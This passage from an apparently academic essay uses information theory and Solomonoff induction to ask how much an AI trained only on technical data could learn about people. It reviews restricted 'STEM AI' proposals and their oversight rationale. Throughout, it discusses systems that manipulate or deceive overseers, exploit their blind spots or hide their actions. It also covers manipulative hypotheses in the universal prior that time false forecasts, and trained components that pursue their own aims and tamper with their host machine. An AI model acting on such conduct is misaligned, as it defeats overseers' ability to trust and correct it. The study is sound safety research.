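The makers of a message can also state their size in it directly. In 2016 the astrophysicist René Heller published a mock alien message as a puzzle. According to the solutions posted by the Planetary Habitability Laboratory (PHL, 2016), the senders were typically 2.45 metres tall and had a lifespan of 180 years. Heller designed the message to convey these facts, whereas the makers of a technical table usually have no reason to include their height.

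Identifying who compiled a table, out of 8.2 billion people, takes log₂(8.2 billion), or about 33 bits. If the table shows a habit that one person in a thousand has, that habit supplies about ten bits and leaves about 8.2 million candidates. The reasoner still needs about 23 bits, and physical law supplies none of them because it does not determine who compiled the table.

The 33 bits pick out one entry in an existing list of people. Writing that list, or describing anyone on it, takes separate information, which would come from the long history that led to those people. Once the reasoner has the table, the phrase "whoever compiled this table" also picks out one person, in very few bits. But a reasoner that knew only this phrase would still need the full 33 bits to find the compiler in a census.

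## What the limits imply for an AI given only technical data

A developer could count bits to make sure that a set of training data contains fewer than a reasoner would need to learn about people. In this section, an AI system is *restricted* if its developers give it only scientific and technical data for that reason.

### Proposals for AI without human models

Kumar and Garrabrant use the example of an AI that designs a new city's mass transit network to explain why someone might want a restricted system. Engineers first run the AI on made-up city data and check its designs. If it has a model of what people approve of, it may produce designs that look good to the engineers but aren't. The engineers' check is then less independent of the system, so passing it is weaker evidence that a design is good.

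Suppose one design in ten is good and good designs always pass the check. If bad designs pass 10% of the time, a pass gives 3.3 bits of evidence and raises the chance that the design is good from 10% to 53%. If the system has learned what the engineers tend to overlook, and bad designs pass 90% of the time, a pass gives 0.15 bits and raises the chance only to 11%. Leaving out human models doesn't fully remove the problem. Engineers who reject and debug every version with a visible flaw will still end up favouring flaws they can't see, though Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker.

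Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. If a bug reversed the sign of the system's objective, they would rather the objective concerned abstract puzzles than human preferences. A faulty system that understood people could find it easier to hide what it was doing. One that cared about human values could become a target for threats from anyone who wanted to influence it. Detailed models of people might be conscious and able to suffer. They might also act as agents with their own aims, although Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk only slightly.

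An earlier proposal, Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, describes an AI that may model minds only in approved, simple ways. Its developers would need a reliable way to detect when it modelled a human, including when it modelled something that humans had partly affected, such as a table of melting points.

Evan Hubinger describes a more direct approach, *STEM AI*, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it was not thinking about anything else. Hubinger notes that such a model could still build other models that think about other things.

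### What a restricted system gives up

Hubinger expects the restriction to severely limit the system's uses, though he thinks advances in protein folding or nanotechnology alone could be worth more than any other form of advanced AI. A STEM AI could not help with research on aligning other AI systems, because its safety depends on it not thinking about humans at all. It might therefore give people the technology to build more dangerous systems without any better idea of how to control them.

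Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, frames the usefulness objection in terms of bits. People want very few of the ways a system could behave, and singling those out takes many bits of information about what people want. The most useful systems will have the most such bits, so they will already have a model of people, even if nobody set out to build one.

Shah and Garrabrant later discussed their disagreement in a moderated conversation. By then Garrabrant's main argument was about oversight. He thought that twenty years of work might let researchers distinguish a system's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people, but he saw no hope of their telling whether a system was thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and did not want to lose it, as keeping a system ignorant of people would require, because people who supervise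 how a system reasons inevitably teach it something about themselves.

Garrabrant and Shah both expected the restricted approach to fail. Garrabrant still wanted more people to work on it, because few did and no other plan satisfied him. Shah preferred to improve human oversight, though he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

### When a fact about the authors pays for itself

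Technical documents are written by people, so even if developers choose only such documents, those people are part of the environment μ that generates the corpus. A reasoner that knows something about them will predict the text better than one that knows nothing.

Consider two explanations of the corpus that differ only in that the second includes some fact about the authors, such as a detailed account of how they choose and round their numbers. The fact makes the second explanation c bits longer and saves an average of s bits on each document. After n documents, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the second explanation is

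s × n − c

If including the fact makes an explanation 10,000 bits longer but saves half a bit per document, the explanations with and without it are equally probable after 20,000 documents. At 10,000 documents, the odds against the longer explanation are 2^5,000 to 1. Twenty documents past the threshold, they are about 1,000:1 in its favour. The savings will vary from one document to the next. If they vary independently with a standard deviation of two bits, the total after 20,000 documents has a standard deviation of about 280 bits, which shifts the threshold by several hundred documents.

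The universal mixture contains both explanations. Compared with a reasoner that knew the fact from the start, it loses about half a bit per document until the threshold and almost nothing afterwards, so its total loss levels off at around 10,000 bits. After a million documents, the fact has saved 500,000 bits, fifty times the number needed to state it.

A fact lengthens the explanation by its conditional complexity given the rest of the explanation, which may be far below its complexity alone. A reasoner can also learn a fact in pieces. If 500 of the 10,000 bits shorten the description of each document by a tenth of a bit, they offset their own length after 5,000 documents. A 10,000-bit fact that shortens each description by only a thousandth of a bit needs ten million documents. We should therefore expect the ideal reasoner to learn the writers' most general habits first.

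Trained language models also have thresholds, but for a different reason. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the 320,000 biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of the training data, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% of the data and about 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

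With biographies at 20% of the data, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model for sixteen times as long, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero. They attribute this to the model's limited capacity. A model that minimises its overall error uses its capacity for whatever reduces the error most, and common patterns in web text reduce it more than rare facts do. The ideal reasoner has no such limit, so only the total saving from learning a fact matters, whereas a trained model's capacity may be better used to store something else.

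Larger models can store rarer facts. When Gu and colleagues held the share of biographies fixed and increased the size of the model, accuracy rose from near zero to above 60% over a narrow range of sizes. Finding no knowledge of people in a small restricted system therefore gives a developer little assurance that a larger one trained on the same data will also lack it.

### How people enter technical data

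The number of bits that a fact about people can save depends on how people affected the data. People can affect data through what they choose to record, the units and notation they use, and their personal style.

| Data | Selection | Units and notation | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw instrument readings | Where the instrument stands, what it measures and when it is on | Sampling rate and number format | Almost none |
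| Tables chosen by people | Which quantities, materials and conditions | Base, units, rounding, symbols | Order of entries, footnotes |
| Formal proofs | Which theorems seemed worth proving | Axioms, definitions, names | Route of the proof, division into lemmas |
| Commented code | What the program is for | Programming language, names, date formats | Layout, mistakes, explanations to other people |

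Raw readings have the fewest human choices in them, but people can still affect an instrument physically. A seismometer near a city picks up traffic, which is lighter at night and at weekends. The planet's rotation could explain the daily cycle, but no natural cycle has a period of exactly seven days, so an ideal reasoner with a year of readings would have reason to suspect organised activity nearby.

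Even the measurement conditions in a table are informative about its makers. Chemists usually list densities at around 20°C and sea-level air pressure. Nothing in physics favours those values, so a reasoner might guess that they are close to the conditions the makers live in.

Most of the information a proof contains about people is in the choice of theorem. Given a theorem and the axioms, a short program can search all possible proofs in order of length and print the first valid one. The shortest proof therefore adds almost no Kolmogorov complexity to the theorem, however long the search takes. A proof that a person wrote usually differs from the shortest one, and each difference depends on how that person thinks. Kumar and Garrabrant make a similar point about puzzles, which contain information about their designers even when the subject is entirely abstract.

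Commented code is the richest of these sources. Programmers write comments where they expect other people to be confused, so knowing what confuses people helps predict the comments. The comments are also in a human language, whose vocabulary covers much more than programming.

### A cap on what the data can reveal

A designer can turn these dependencies into a guarantee. Let F be the facts about people that the designer wants to keep from the system. Let C be all the human choices and actions that affected the data, and let N be everything else that did, such as the laws of physics. The data D follow from N and C together, so D cannot contain more information about F than N and C do:

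I(F;D) ≤ I(F;N) + I(F;C|N)

The first term on the right is what nature alone implies about people, for example that a thinking creature contains a great many molecules. No filter can remove this without removing the science too. The second term is the information that human choices add for someone who already knows N. It cannot exceed the total uncertainty about those choices:

I(F;C|N) ≤ H(C|N)

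Beyond what nature implies, a system restricted to technical data can gain no more information about humans than its data contains. Further computation on the data does not raise this limit, because processing cannot add information. Information that programmers built into the system's code counts separately, as in Levin's theorem.

A repeated choice adds to H(C|N) only once. If 1,000 tables each used a base between 2 and 20, chosen independently and with equal probability, the bases would add about 4,250 bits. If all the tables share one base chosen the same way, it adds only about 4.2 bits, and the tables after the first give no further information about it.

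Nobody can calculate H(C|N) for a real corpus, but its compressed size sets a crude upper limit. A corpus that compresses to one megabyte contains at most about eight million bits of information about anything. For one that compresses to a terabyte, the limit is eight trillion bits, which is too high to be reassuring. To get a tighter limit, the designer would need a program that predicts the part of the data that nature accounts for, and could then count only the rest.

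Measuring how much a trained system has learned about humans is also hard. One could train a second system, an adversary, to extract facts about humans from the first system's internal states. But a comment under Christiano's *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) notes that this works only if the adversary does not already have those facts. No one can measure the mutual information directly either, because that would mean repeating the training in worlds where humans are different. If the designer limits how much the adversary can learn or compute, the first system might contain a good deal of information about humans in a form that the adversary does not detect.

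### Rewriting the data

The designer can lower the cap by converting the data into a standard form before training. Suppose a compiler picks 100 materials from a catalogue of 1,000 and lists them in any order they like. There are 100! possible orders, so the order can carry up to log₂(100!), or about 525 bits. Sorting the entries by density removes all of that information. Sorting doesn't remove the information in the choice of materials, which can be up to about 464 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 100 materials out of 1,000.

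Other conversions remove other choices. The designer can express every length as a multiple of the hydrogen atom's radius, replace names with arbitrary numbers and delete comments from code. A theorem prover can replace each human proof with the first one that a fixed search finds, which removes the style of the proof but leaves the choice of theorem. Changing the number base removes less than it seems to, because values rounded in decimal are still recognisable in binary. To remove the signs of rounding, someone would have to measure or calculate the values again, or add random noise.

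By Levin's theorem, the conversion program can also add information about people, up to about its own length. If a 2,000-bit program puts properties in the order its author finds natural, some of those bits end up in the data.

Selection is harder to remove because someone has to decide what the data are about. The designer can reduce it by replacing individual choices with a rule, such as including every stable compound of up to five atoms. A person still chose the rule, but stating it may take only a few dozen bits, compared with hundreds for a hand-picked list. The drawback is a lot of data about compounds that interest nobody.

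One might instead leave the data unchanged and forbid the system to model people. Yudkowsky (2015) explains in *Epistemic exclusion* that this is difficult because most facts are connected to many others. A system that had to predict everything except the contents of someone's basement might build something that was not technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose. Similarly, a system forbidden to model the people who wrote its tables could end up with a detailed model of "the process that rounds to multiples of ten". Yudkowsky adds that a partial exclusion may be good enough, since the practical reasons for it rarely require both perfect ignorance of the excluded subject and perfect prediction of everything else.

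### Questions and feedback

All of this concerns the training data, but people also reveal things about themselves when they use the system. If Q is everything they type into it, the total becomes

I(F;D,Q) = I(F;D) + I(F;Q|D)

A yes-or-no approval adds at most one bit. A thousand approvals a day could add up to 365,000 bits in a year, nearly 800 times as much as the selection of materials in the example above. A question in ordinary language can carry many more bits than an approval, and it shows what its author wants and what they don't know.

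The system may also need few observations to learn about its users. The length-based bound on future error from Chernov and colleagues is K(μ|x) + K(l). Here x is the technical corpus, l is its length, and μ now includes the users. Suppose a description of the users takes a million bits from scratch but only 200,000 once the reasoner has the corpus, because it can reuse what it knows about chemistry, statistics and decision-making. Its further logarithmic loss is then at most about 200,000 bits, since K(l) is negligible. If each exchange with a user supplied 100 new bits, 2,000 exchanges could be enough. If users only approved or disapproved, each exchange would supply at most one bit, and the reasoner would need at least 200,000 of them.

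None of the 800,000 bits that the corpus saves has to be human-dependent, so the cap does not limit them. A system could finish training with almost no information about people and still be very well placed to learn about them.

How much the AI learns about people from feedback depends on what the feedback is about. A program that checks proofs can train a system without revealing anything about people beyond what the choice of problems reveals. People who comment on how the system reasons reveal much more. In the conversation with Garrabrant, Shah accepted this for physics. He guessed that comments on the reasoning might multiply the human information tenfold, though he said he had made up the figure. For sales or marketing, he thought they might add 1%, because the task itself already requires so much knowledge of people.

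Christiano considered hiding information about humans from a system so that it would answer questions honestly instead of predicting what a person would say. The prediction would be harder for a system that knew little about people. He concluded that some information would inevitably leak through human artefacts, which show what concepts people find natural. Training the system to answer questions would also give it enough information to work out how people see the world. He compared the approach to "security through obscurity", because its safety would depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that kept getting better at finding them.

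### Amounts of information and amounts of danger

The cap can rule out detailed knowledge. Suppose a full psychological profile of an overseer has 10,000 bits of uncertainty, with all possible profiles equally likely, and the system has at most 464 bits of information about people. By Fano's inequality, it will get the whole profile right less than 5% of the time. But manipulation may not require the whole profile, and 464 bits could include the few that matter. For example, the fact that overseers approve almost anything late on a Friday amounts to very few bits, but it could be more useful to the system than thousands of bits about how people round numbers.

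A system can also do harm without knowing much about humans. Hubinger thinks it likely that the most capable STEM AIs would, in the limit, pursue goals that put them at odds with people. Shah accepted that ignorance of humans would make a somewhat superhuman system safer, because deceiving people successfully requires a model of them. A far more capable system seeking resources would have a reason to study the outside world, including people, and could learn about them quickly. The cap would not help then, because it covers only the data the designers supplied.

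Knowledge of people may not be the right thing to limit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would need to understand human authors quite well, because it has to separate the truth of a statement from what people who may lie or be mistaken have written about it. The system is meant to be safe because it has no goals, and it outputs only the best available estimates of probabilities. A commenter on Arbital's page doubts that restricted systems would solve much. If an AI became dangerous as soon as it started thinking about people, the commenter writes, that would suggest something was already deeply wrong with it.

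## Where the ideal misleads about real systems

The limits on what a restricted system could infer about people apply to a reasoner with unlimited computing power and no starting knowledge beyond a preference for short programs. Real systems have far less computing power, so they usually learn less than the ideal from the same data. But they also start with code and designs that people made, which can let them learn more. The ideal's answer also depends on the universal computer used to measure program length.

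### The choice of computer

The bit counts for facts about people ranged from 2 bits for a rough body size to 33 bits for the identity of a table's compiler, but they assumed simple starting odds. M's actual starting odds depend on the universal computer used to define it. Suppose two universal computers can each emulate the other with an interpreter of 100 bytes, or 800 bits. Switching computers could then lengthen one hypothesis's description by 800 bits and shorten its rival's by 800. The evidence needed to bring the two hypotheses to even odds would change by up to 1,600 bits, nearly fifty times the 33 bits that identify the compiler.

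The same problem affects predictors that imitate M. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* considers a predictor trained on the mixture for one computer and tested under the weights of another. The predictor's average-case guarantee keeps the same form, but the constants can grow exponentially with the interpreter's length. If an environment's description lengths on the two computers differ by at most c, its weights can differ by a factor of up to 4^c, which is a 482-digit number when c = 800.

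The choice of computer affects only the starting odds, so each digit of a base-ten table still gives about 0.26 bits of evidence for base ten over base twelve. About 6,100 digits, which fit on a few pages, would overcome even a 1,600-bit disadvantage. But if a whole corpus contains only twenty bits of evidence about some fact, the choice of computer can determine what the reasoner believes about it.

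Philosophers disagree about how much the choice of computer matters. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) notes that the difference in complexity per symbol between two fixed computers shrinks to zero as the data grow. But if the data are fixed first, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything", depending on which computers one then chooses. He also doubts that M's preference for simplicity explains its success. Feeding universal computers tosses of a biased coin produces the same class of universal mixtures, even though a program's weight then no longer depends only on its length. M predicts well because it gives every computable environment some weight, however one describes the weights.

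Averaging over all universal computers doesn't remove the need to choose one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that the universal mixtures and the priors that come from universal computers form the same class, so a weighted average over computers amounts to choosing another computer. *Realism about the external world* (2026) instead counts as predictions of the theory only those that hold for every universal computer. This includes the prediction that a long run of ones will probably continue, but not the claim that a reasoner needs 33 bits to identify someone.

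Defenders of Solomonoff induction can also answer that the choice of computer stops mattering in the long run, because mixtures built on different computers converge to the same predictions in any computable environment. When critics object that nobody can compute M, defenders suggest using a computable approximation. According to Sterkenburg, the philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that defenders cannot rely on both answers, because two computable approximations need not converge to the same predictions.

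Ebtekar, Hutter and colleagues accept that no absolute measure of simplicity exists, and propose measuring how accessible information is to a particular reasoner instead. The text of *Hamlet* takes more than a million bits to write out, but someone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only its title. Their ideal reasoner can look up whatever its builders have, including an interpreter for any other computer, so the choice of starting computer no longer matters much.

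If this reply is right, there is no single number of bits that an ideal reasoner needs, because the number depends on the information the reasoner starts with. For a restricted system, a number that takes this starting information into account is arguably more useful, since the system's developers can at least list what they gave it.

### Simple to the ideal, noise to everyone else

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks like coin tosses. Suppose the seed has 256 bits, the generator's program has 10,000 bits, and the output has a billion. The program and seed together describe the output in about 10,256 bits, so M guesses at most about 10,256 of the billion bits wrong, ignoring constants.

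If the generator is secure, no feasible method can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance, so a real system will get about half a billion wrong. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible seeds, and a computer that tested a billion billion every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. More output doesn't help, because the first few hundred bits almost certainly fit only one seed already, and the difficulty is in finding it.

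Encryption creates the same gap for facts about people. Suppose a technical archive includes encrypted personnel files and that the key has 256 bits. Anyone with both the encrypted files and the key could read them, and the key can supply at most 256 bits of information. So if F stands for the facts about people in the files,

I(F; encrypted files) ≥ I(F; readable files) − 256

If the readable files contain ten million bits about people, the encrypted files contain at least 9,999,744. The cap on what a restricted system can learn would have to include nearly all of those bits, although a real system without the key could use none of them. Nobody has proved that secure generators or ciphers exist, but everyday cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

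Every real predictor also fails on some simple sequence, and showing this requires no assumption about cryptography. The argument comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by calculating the predictor's forecast at each step and writing down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns to predict this sequence, but a program for the sequence needs only the predictor's code and a few extra instructions. If the predictor has a million bits of code, M makes at most about a million wrong guesses on the sequence, while the predictor keeps getting it wrong forever.

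A computable approximation of M is one such predictor, so it loses M's guarantee for all computable environments. The approximations don't improve steadily either. Sterkenburg proves that no procedure can approach M's conditional predictions from below, so someone who has computed for a while cannot tell whether the current estimate is close. He adds that for any computable method, some choice of universal computer and time limit makes the method count as an approximation of M. We therefore can't infer what a real system would learn from a physics table just because it is called an approximation of Solomonoff induction.

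### Finding a short program

One reader of *That Alien Message* estimated on a forum how far brute force could get. The reader imagined using every atom in the Milky Way as a computer for a hundred years, with a million atom-seconds to test each program. That is enough to search programs of up to about 30 bytes. The same reader had found a 64-byte ray tracer, a program that draws pictures of three-dimensional scenes. The search would not reach even this program, and a description of the scene would take far more bytes.

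Others replied that nobody would search this way. A reasoner could start with a million ideas about what a grid of numbers might represent, such as a flat picture of solid objects, and improve a model of each idea step by step. This can take far fewer tests when the reasoner can recognise partial success. Suppose a 64-byte program consists of sixteen four-byte parts. If the reasoner can tell when it has found each part, it needs at most 16 × 2³², or about 69 billion, tests. If it can recognise only the complete program, it may need 2⁵¹², a number with 155 digits.

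With a secure generator, a seed with 255 correct bits and one wrong one produces output that looks no closer to the truth than the output of any other wrong seed. With most regularities in scientific data, a slightly wrong value for a constant gives slightly wrong predictions, so a reasoner can improve the value step by step. The forum participant who proposed the galaxy-sized search also pointed out that people did not find ray tracers by searching through code. They learned physics first, from far more data than one image. Additional data can therefore reduce computing time as well as provide evidence, and a real system may need many more observations than the ideal reasoner to find the same explanation.

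### What speed costs in data

One way to make the ideal more realistic is to penalise slow explanations. A *speed prior*, an idea of Schmidhuber's, does this by lowering the weight of programs that take a long time to run. In one variant, a program's weight is 2 to the minus its length, divided by the number of steps it needs to print the data. Doubling the running time then costs as much as one extra bit of length. If the true program has k bits and takes n² steps to print n symbols, the total logarithmic loss is at most

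k + 2 log₂ n

For a trillion symbols, the penalty for running time is only about 80 bits.

In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) showed that a prior of this kind predicts well in environments, including random ones, whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length). The prior is computable, unlike M, but their method for computing it can take doubly exponential time, and they proved that no polynomial-time method exists. The pseudorandom generator shows why the penalty doesn't solve the problem. The generator runs quickly, so a speed prior barely penalises it and would predict its output almost as well as M does. Finding the seed is the slow part, and the penalty doesn't count that time.

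A result from 2026 states when fast prediction is possible. Suppose an efficient algorithm can tell strings that a short, fast program could have printed from strings that have no comparably short program at all. Under this assumption, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* explains, Hirahara and Nanashima proved that a polynomial-time method can predict the output of every short, fast random program. The ideal needs on the order of

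s / (ε² δ)

observations, where s is the length of the program that generates the data, ε is the error allowed in the forecast probabilities, and δ is the share of steps at which the forecast may miss that target. The fast method needs on the order of

n² s / (ε⁶ δ⁵)

where n is the number of bits in each observation. For single bits, a program of 1,000 bits, and both tolerances at 10%, the ideal needs about a million observations and the fast method about a hundred trillion, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Whether a fast method could match the ideal's requirement is an open problem.

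A direct version of Solomonoff's method would find the fast programs that print the whole past and see how they continue. The known procedure for this takes time exponential in the *computational depth* of the past, which is roughly the number of extra bits that a description needs if it must also run quickly. That depth can be about as large as s, and 2^1,000 steps are infeasible. Hirahara and Nanashima's proof instead cuts the past into blocks. Candidate programs may read all the earlier blocks freely and need to account only for the part of the current block that has already arrived. The depths of the blocks, each measured given the earlier ones, add up to little more than the depth of the whole. With enough blocks, the average depth is only about the logarithm of the running time, so a procedure that takes time exponential in that depth becomes feasible.

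The assumption is strong, because it would break modern cryptography. A pseudorandom generator's output has a short, fast program, while almost all truly random strings of that length do not, so the assumed algorithm would tell them apart. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) notes the converse, that under standard cryptographic assumptions the kind of sampling used in earlier proofs of this sort is provably infeasible. If those assumptions hold, no feasible learner will succeed in some environments that have short, fast programs, and there is no limit to how much the ideal overstates what real systems can learn from them.

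These hardness results concern methods that must work on every short, fast program. The survey of learning and compression points out that practical data have more structure, so the success of modern machine learning doesn't contradict them. Narrower guarantees are also possible without any consequences for cryptography. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) replaces Kolmogorov complexity with measures that a computer can work with efficiently, and obtains polynomial-time predictors with proven limits on their mistakes. Some run in time barely more than proportional to the length of the data. The limits hold only for sequences that are simple by those measures, so anyone applying them to a technical corpus would first have to show that the traces of its authors are simple in the same sense.

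### Knowledge built in before training

The ideal can also understate what a real system would learn. A reasoner with no background knowledge may need about 1,000 binary observations to identify a 1,000-bit environment, but a system whose code already contains 900 of those bits may need only about 100.

Every learner needs some initial preference, as the example of the unknown function showed, and Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same argument to evolution. If every possible rule of behaviour were equally common in the initial population, the creatures that survived three days of tests would do no better than chance on the fourth. They suggest that natural selection had a better start because simple mechanisms arise by chance more often than complicated ones, and that each generation then inherited a better starting point than the last.

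Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, work out what the ideal pays when nobody has given it a suitable model. They consider statistical models with adjustable parameters, such as a coin with an unknown bias or a small neural network. M's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the model's best parameter setting by at most

a constant + λ log n

for n observations, leaving out a smaller term that only lowers the limit. The constant includes the length of the model's description, which M pays for once. The number λ, called the *learning coefficient*, measures how much information the data must supply to settle the parameters.

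For the coin, λ is one half. After n tosses, we know the bias to within about 1/√n, and specifying a number that precisely takes ½ log₂ n bits, or about 10 bits for a million tosses. In ordinary models λ is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour, so λ may be much lower. With a thousand parameters, a million observations require up to about 10,000 bits beyond the description of the model if λ = 500, and up to about 1,000 if λ = 50.

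To prove the limit, Troiani and Murfet construct a single program that picks parameters at random and prints data from the resulting model. The program starts with the whole range of possible values and keeps choosing smaller regions within it as it prints, because choosing exact parameters at the start would take infinitely many random bits. The regions shrink fast enough that the error in the logarithm of the probability at step t is at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.6, however long the data are. The program is one of those in M, so M cannot do much worse than the model.

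If people have already given a system a good model, its advantage over M is at most about the length of the model's description. If that length is 100,000 bits, the head start hardly matters for a corpus of a trillion bits, but it could matter a great deal over 2,000 exchanges with users that supply 100 bits each. The theorem assumes independent observations from one unchanging source, and it gives an upper limit on the ideal's loss, so it doesn't establish how quickly a trained neural network would learn.

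Some of the built-in knowledge may be about people. Language models read text as fragments from a fixed list, which developers usually make by counting which character sequences are common in ordinary writing. A list of 50,000 fragments with six characters each has 300,000 characters, or 2.4 million bits before compression. It may include common first names, cities and swear words. The cap on the training data does not cover this list. A developer who trains a restricted system on carefully filtered tables but reuses such a list gives the system far more information about people than the 464 bits in the choice of 100 materials.

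A network's design also affects which patterns it learns easily. Ebtekar and colleagues cite early evidence that large neural networks tend to learn functions that much smaller networks could compute, which resembles the way M gives more weight to short programs. They say it is not yet known whether this tendency extends to all short programs, or what it means for practical training methods. Sterkenburg thinks the comparison with Solomonoff induction adds little. Every computable learner has assumptions that suit some data and fail on others, and he would rather find out what those assumptions are. On that view, a developer who wants to know whether a network will pick up its authors' rounding habits has to study networks, since M does not give patterns more weight because networks learn them easily.

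### Few errors can still be disastrous

Solomonoff's bound treats errors of the same size alike, however much harm they do. Hutter's extension to decisions covers any loss between 0 and 1. A mistake a million times as harmful as an ordinary one has to fit on the same scale, which means either counting each ordinary mistake as a millionth or raising the limit a millionfold. If M's forecasts control a power station, one of the thousand wrong guesses that the bound allows in a 1,000-bit environment could still destroy the station.

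Random errors would rarely fall on the most important steps, but in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), Christiano argued that M's errors might not be random. M includes short programs that simulate universes, and some of those universes may contain intelligent beings. These beings could realise that people elsewhere use M to make decisions, and that M's forecasts depend partly on programs like the one that generates their own universe. They could then try to influence those decisions.

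They would first choose a place in their universe that is easy to specify, so that a short bridge rule could read data from it. They would then write the data that some decision-maker using M is likely to see there. As long as this data matched what the decision-maker observed, the hypothesis "simulate this universe and read that place" would keep its weight. At an important moment, they would write something false that served their own aims.

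This works only if their hypothesis has at least roughly as much weight as the honest one. Christiano thinks it might, because the beings can work out for themselves which decisions are worth influencing, and M does not penalize a hypothesis for the computing time their thinking takes. Suppose the honest hypothesis needs Hutter's 111 bits to locate one observer in our universe, while the manipulative one needs 50 bits to specify where the beings write and 20 to pick one of the million data streams they write there. If everything else takes equally many bits, the manipulative hypothesis is 41 bits shorter, which gives it odds of about two trillion to one over the honest one. Only the 111 comes from a published estimate; the 50 and the 20 are invented, and nobody knows the true lengths.

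The honest hypothesis could also come out ahead, because it might use the same shortcut and describe its observer as someone about to make an important decision, which could take far fewer than 111 bits. The beings would also have to guess which universal computer the decision-maker uses, since that determines which places are easy to specify. And they would need the ability and the desire to spend resources on people they could never meet.

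Another reply relies on the bound on M's total error, which holds whatever the programs in the mixture are designed to do. In a forum discussion of a version of Solomonoff induction with limited programs, one participant objected that manipulative hypotheses predict very well on average, so they stay well within the bound, and that their errors can be deliberately timed. A small calculation supports the objection. Suppose a manipulative hypothesis is 10 bits shorter than the true one, so it starts with odds of 1,024:1 in its favor, and the two agree on everything except a few important steps. At each of those steps, the true hypothesis gives the correct symbol a probability of 100%, and the manipulative one gives it 10%.

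| Important step | Odds for the manipulative hypothesis | M's probability for the correct symbol |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,024:1 | 10% |
| Second | 102:1 | 11% |
| Third | 10:1 | 18% |
| Fourth | 1:1 | 54% |

*The calculation ignores all other hypotheses in the mixture.*

M is wrong at the first three important steps, which could be years apart. Its total logarithmic loss still stays below 10 bits, as the theorem requires.

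Limits on computing time considerably weaken the argument for real systems. No AI system can simulate a universe until intelligent life appears in it, so programs that do this cannot directly affect its forecasts. In this respect the ideal may be less trustworthy than a system with far less computing power. A smaller version of the problem could remain if training produced a component with its own aims, which predicted accurately for as long as that served them. Such a component might also be able to interfere with the machine that runs it, as real code sometimes can, whereas the programs in M can only print symbols.

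## What trained models infer from indirect data

Theory leaves a wide gap between what an ideal reasoner could learn from a body of data and what a feasible one would, and experiments can measure parts of that gap. In some experiments, researchers train networks on problems for which they can calculate the ideal predictions, or at least a limit on the ideal reasoner's loss. In others, they hide a fact in the training data and check whether a model finds it.

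### Networks trained on random programs

Researchers can train a network to imitate M without calculating M. They run random bits as programs on a universal computer and train the network on the outputs. Each output appears with the probability M assigns it, so a network with the lowest possible average loss on these outputs must make the same predictions as M.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this with a programming language of seven instructions. The researchers stopped each program after 1,000 steps, since it might otherwise run forever, and kept at most 256 symbols of its output. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on about 64 million sequences.

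Nobody can calculate the loss of Solomonoff's predictor, M, so the researchers needed a substitute to judge the results. They took the program behind each test sequence, deleted instructions that cancelled out, and used the weight of the shortened program to set an upper limit on M's loss. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit without seeing the programs, and larger networks generally did better than smaller ones. But the limit is loose because M also counts every other program that prints the same sequence. M's true loss could be far lower, so the result doesn't show how close the networks came to it.

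Trained networks can be compared exactly with an ideal predictor on a simpler class of sequences, because a known algorithm calculates the ideal predictions. In these sequences, the chance that the next bit is a 1 depends on the last few bits, and the values of those bits determine how many of them matter. After training on such sequences, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM (an older kind of network that carries a running memory from step to step) both matched the algorithm.

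The match held only for sequences of the length used in training. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the networks on sequences four times as long, the transformers failed badly and the LSTMs got worse more gradually. The exact algorithm works at any length. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) identifies how transformers represent positions in a sequence as the likely cause of their failure.

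The same review describes networks trained to predict a coin whose bias changes at unannounced times. Over 256 tosses, the difference between their total loss and the exact predictor's was on the order of 0.01 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). When tested on a different pattern of changes, the networks did worse than the exact predictor for that pattern, as the exact predictor for their training pattern would. They had learned the starting odds built into their training data, which differ from M's.

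Training on the outputs of random programs should give a model broader starting odds, and Grau-Moya and colleagues found some sign of this. Transformers trained only on these outputs became slightly more accurate on fifteen other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that the networks share the ideal reasoner's universality.

A network's average performance also says little about rare cases. Suppose its expected loss on the training mixture is within η bits of the ideal's. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* proves that its extra squared error, averaged over environments as in training, is then at most η ln 2. For a family of environments with only a share λ of the training weight, the limit on the extra error is of the order of

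log(1/λ) + η/λ

If η is one bit and λ is one in a million, the second term is a million. A network could therefore come very close to the ideal overall and still miss habits of an author that affect only a rare kind of document. Giving that kind of document a larger share of the training data would tighten the limit.

### Language models as general predictors

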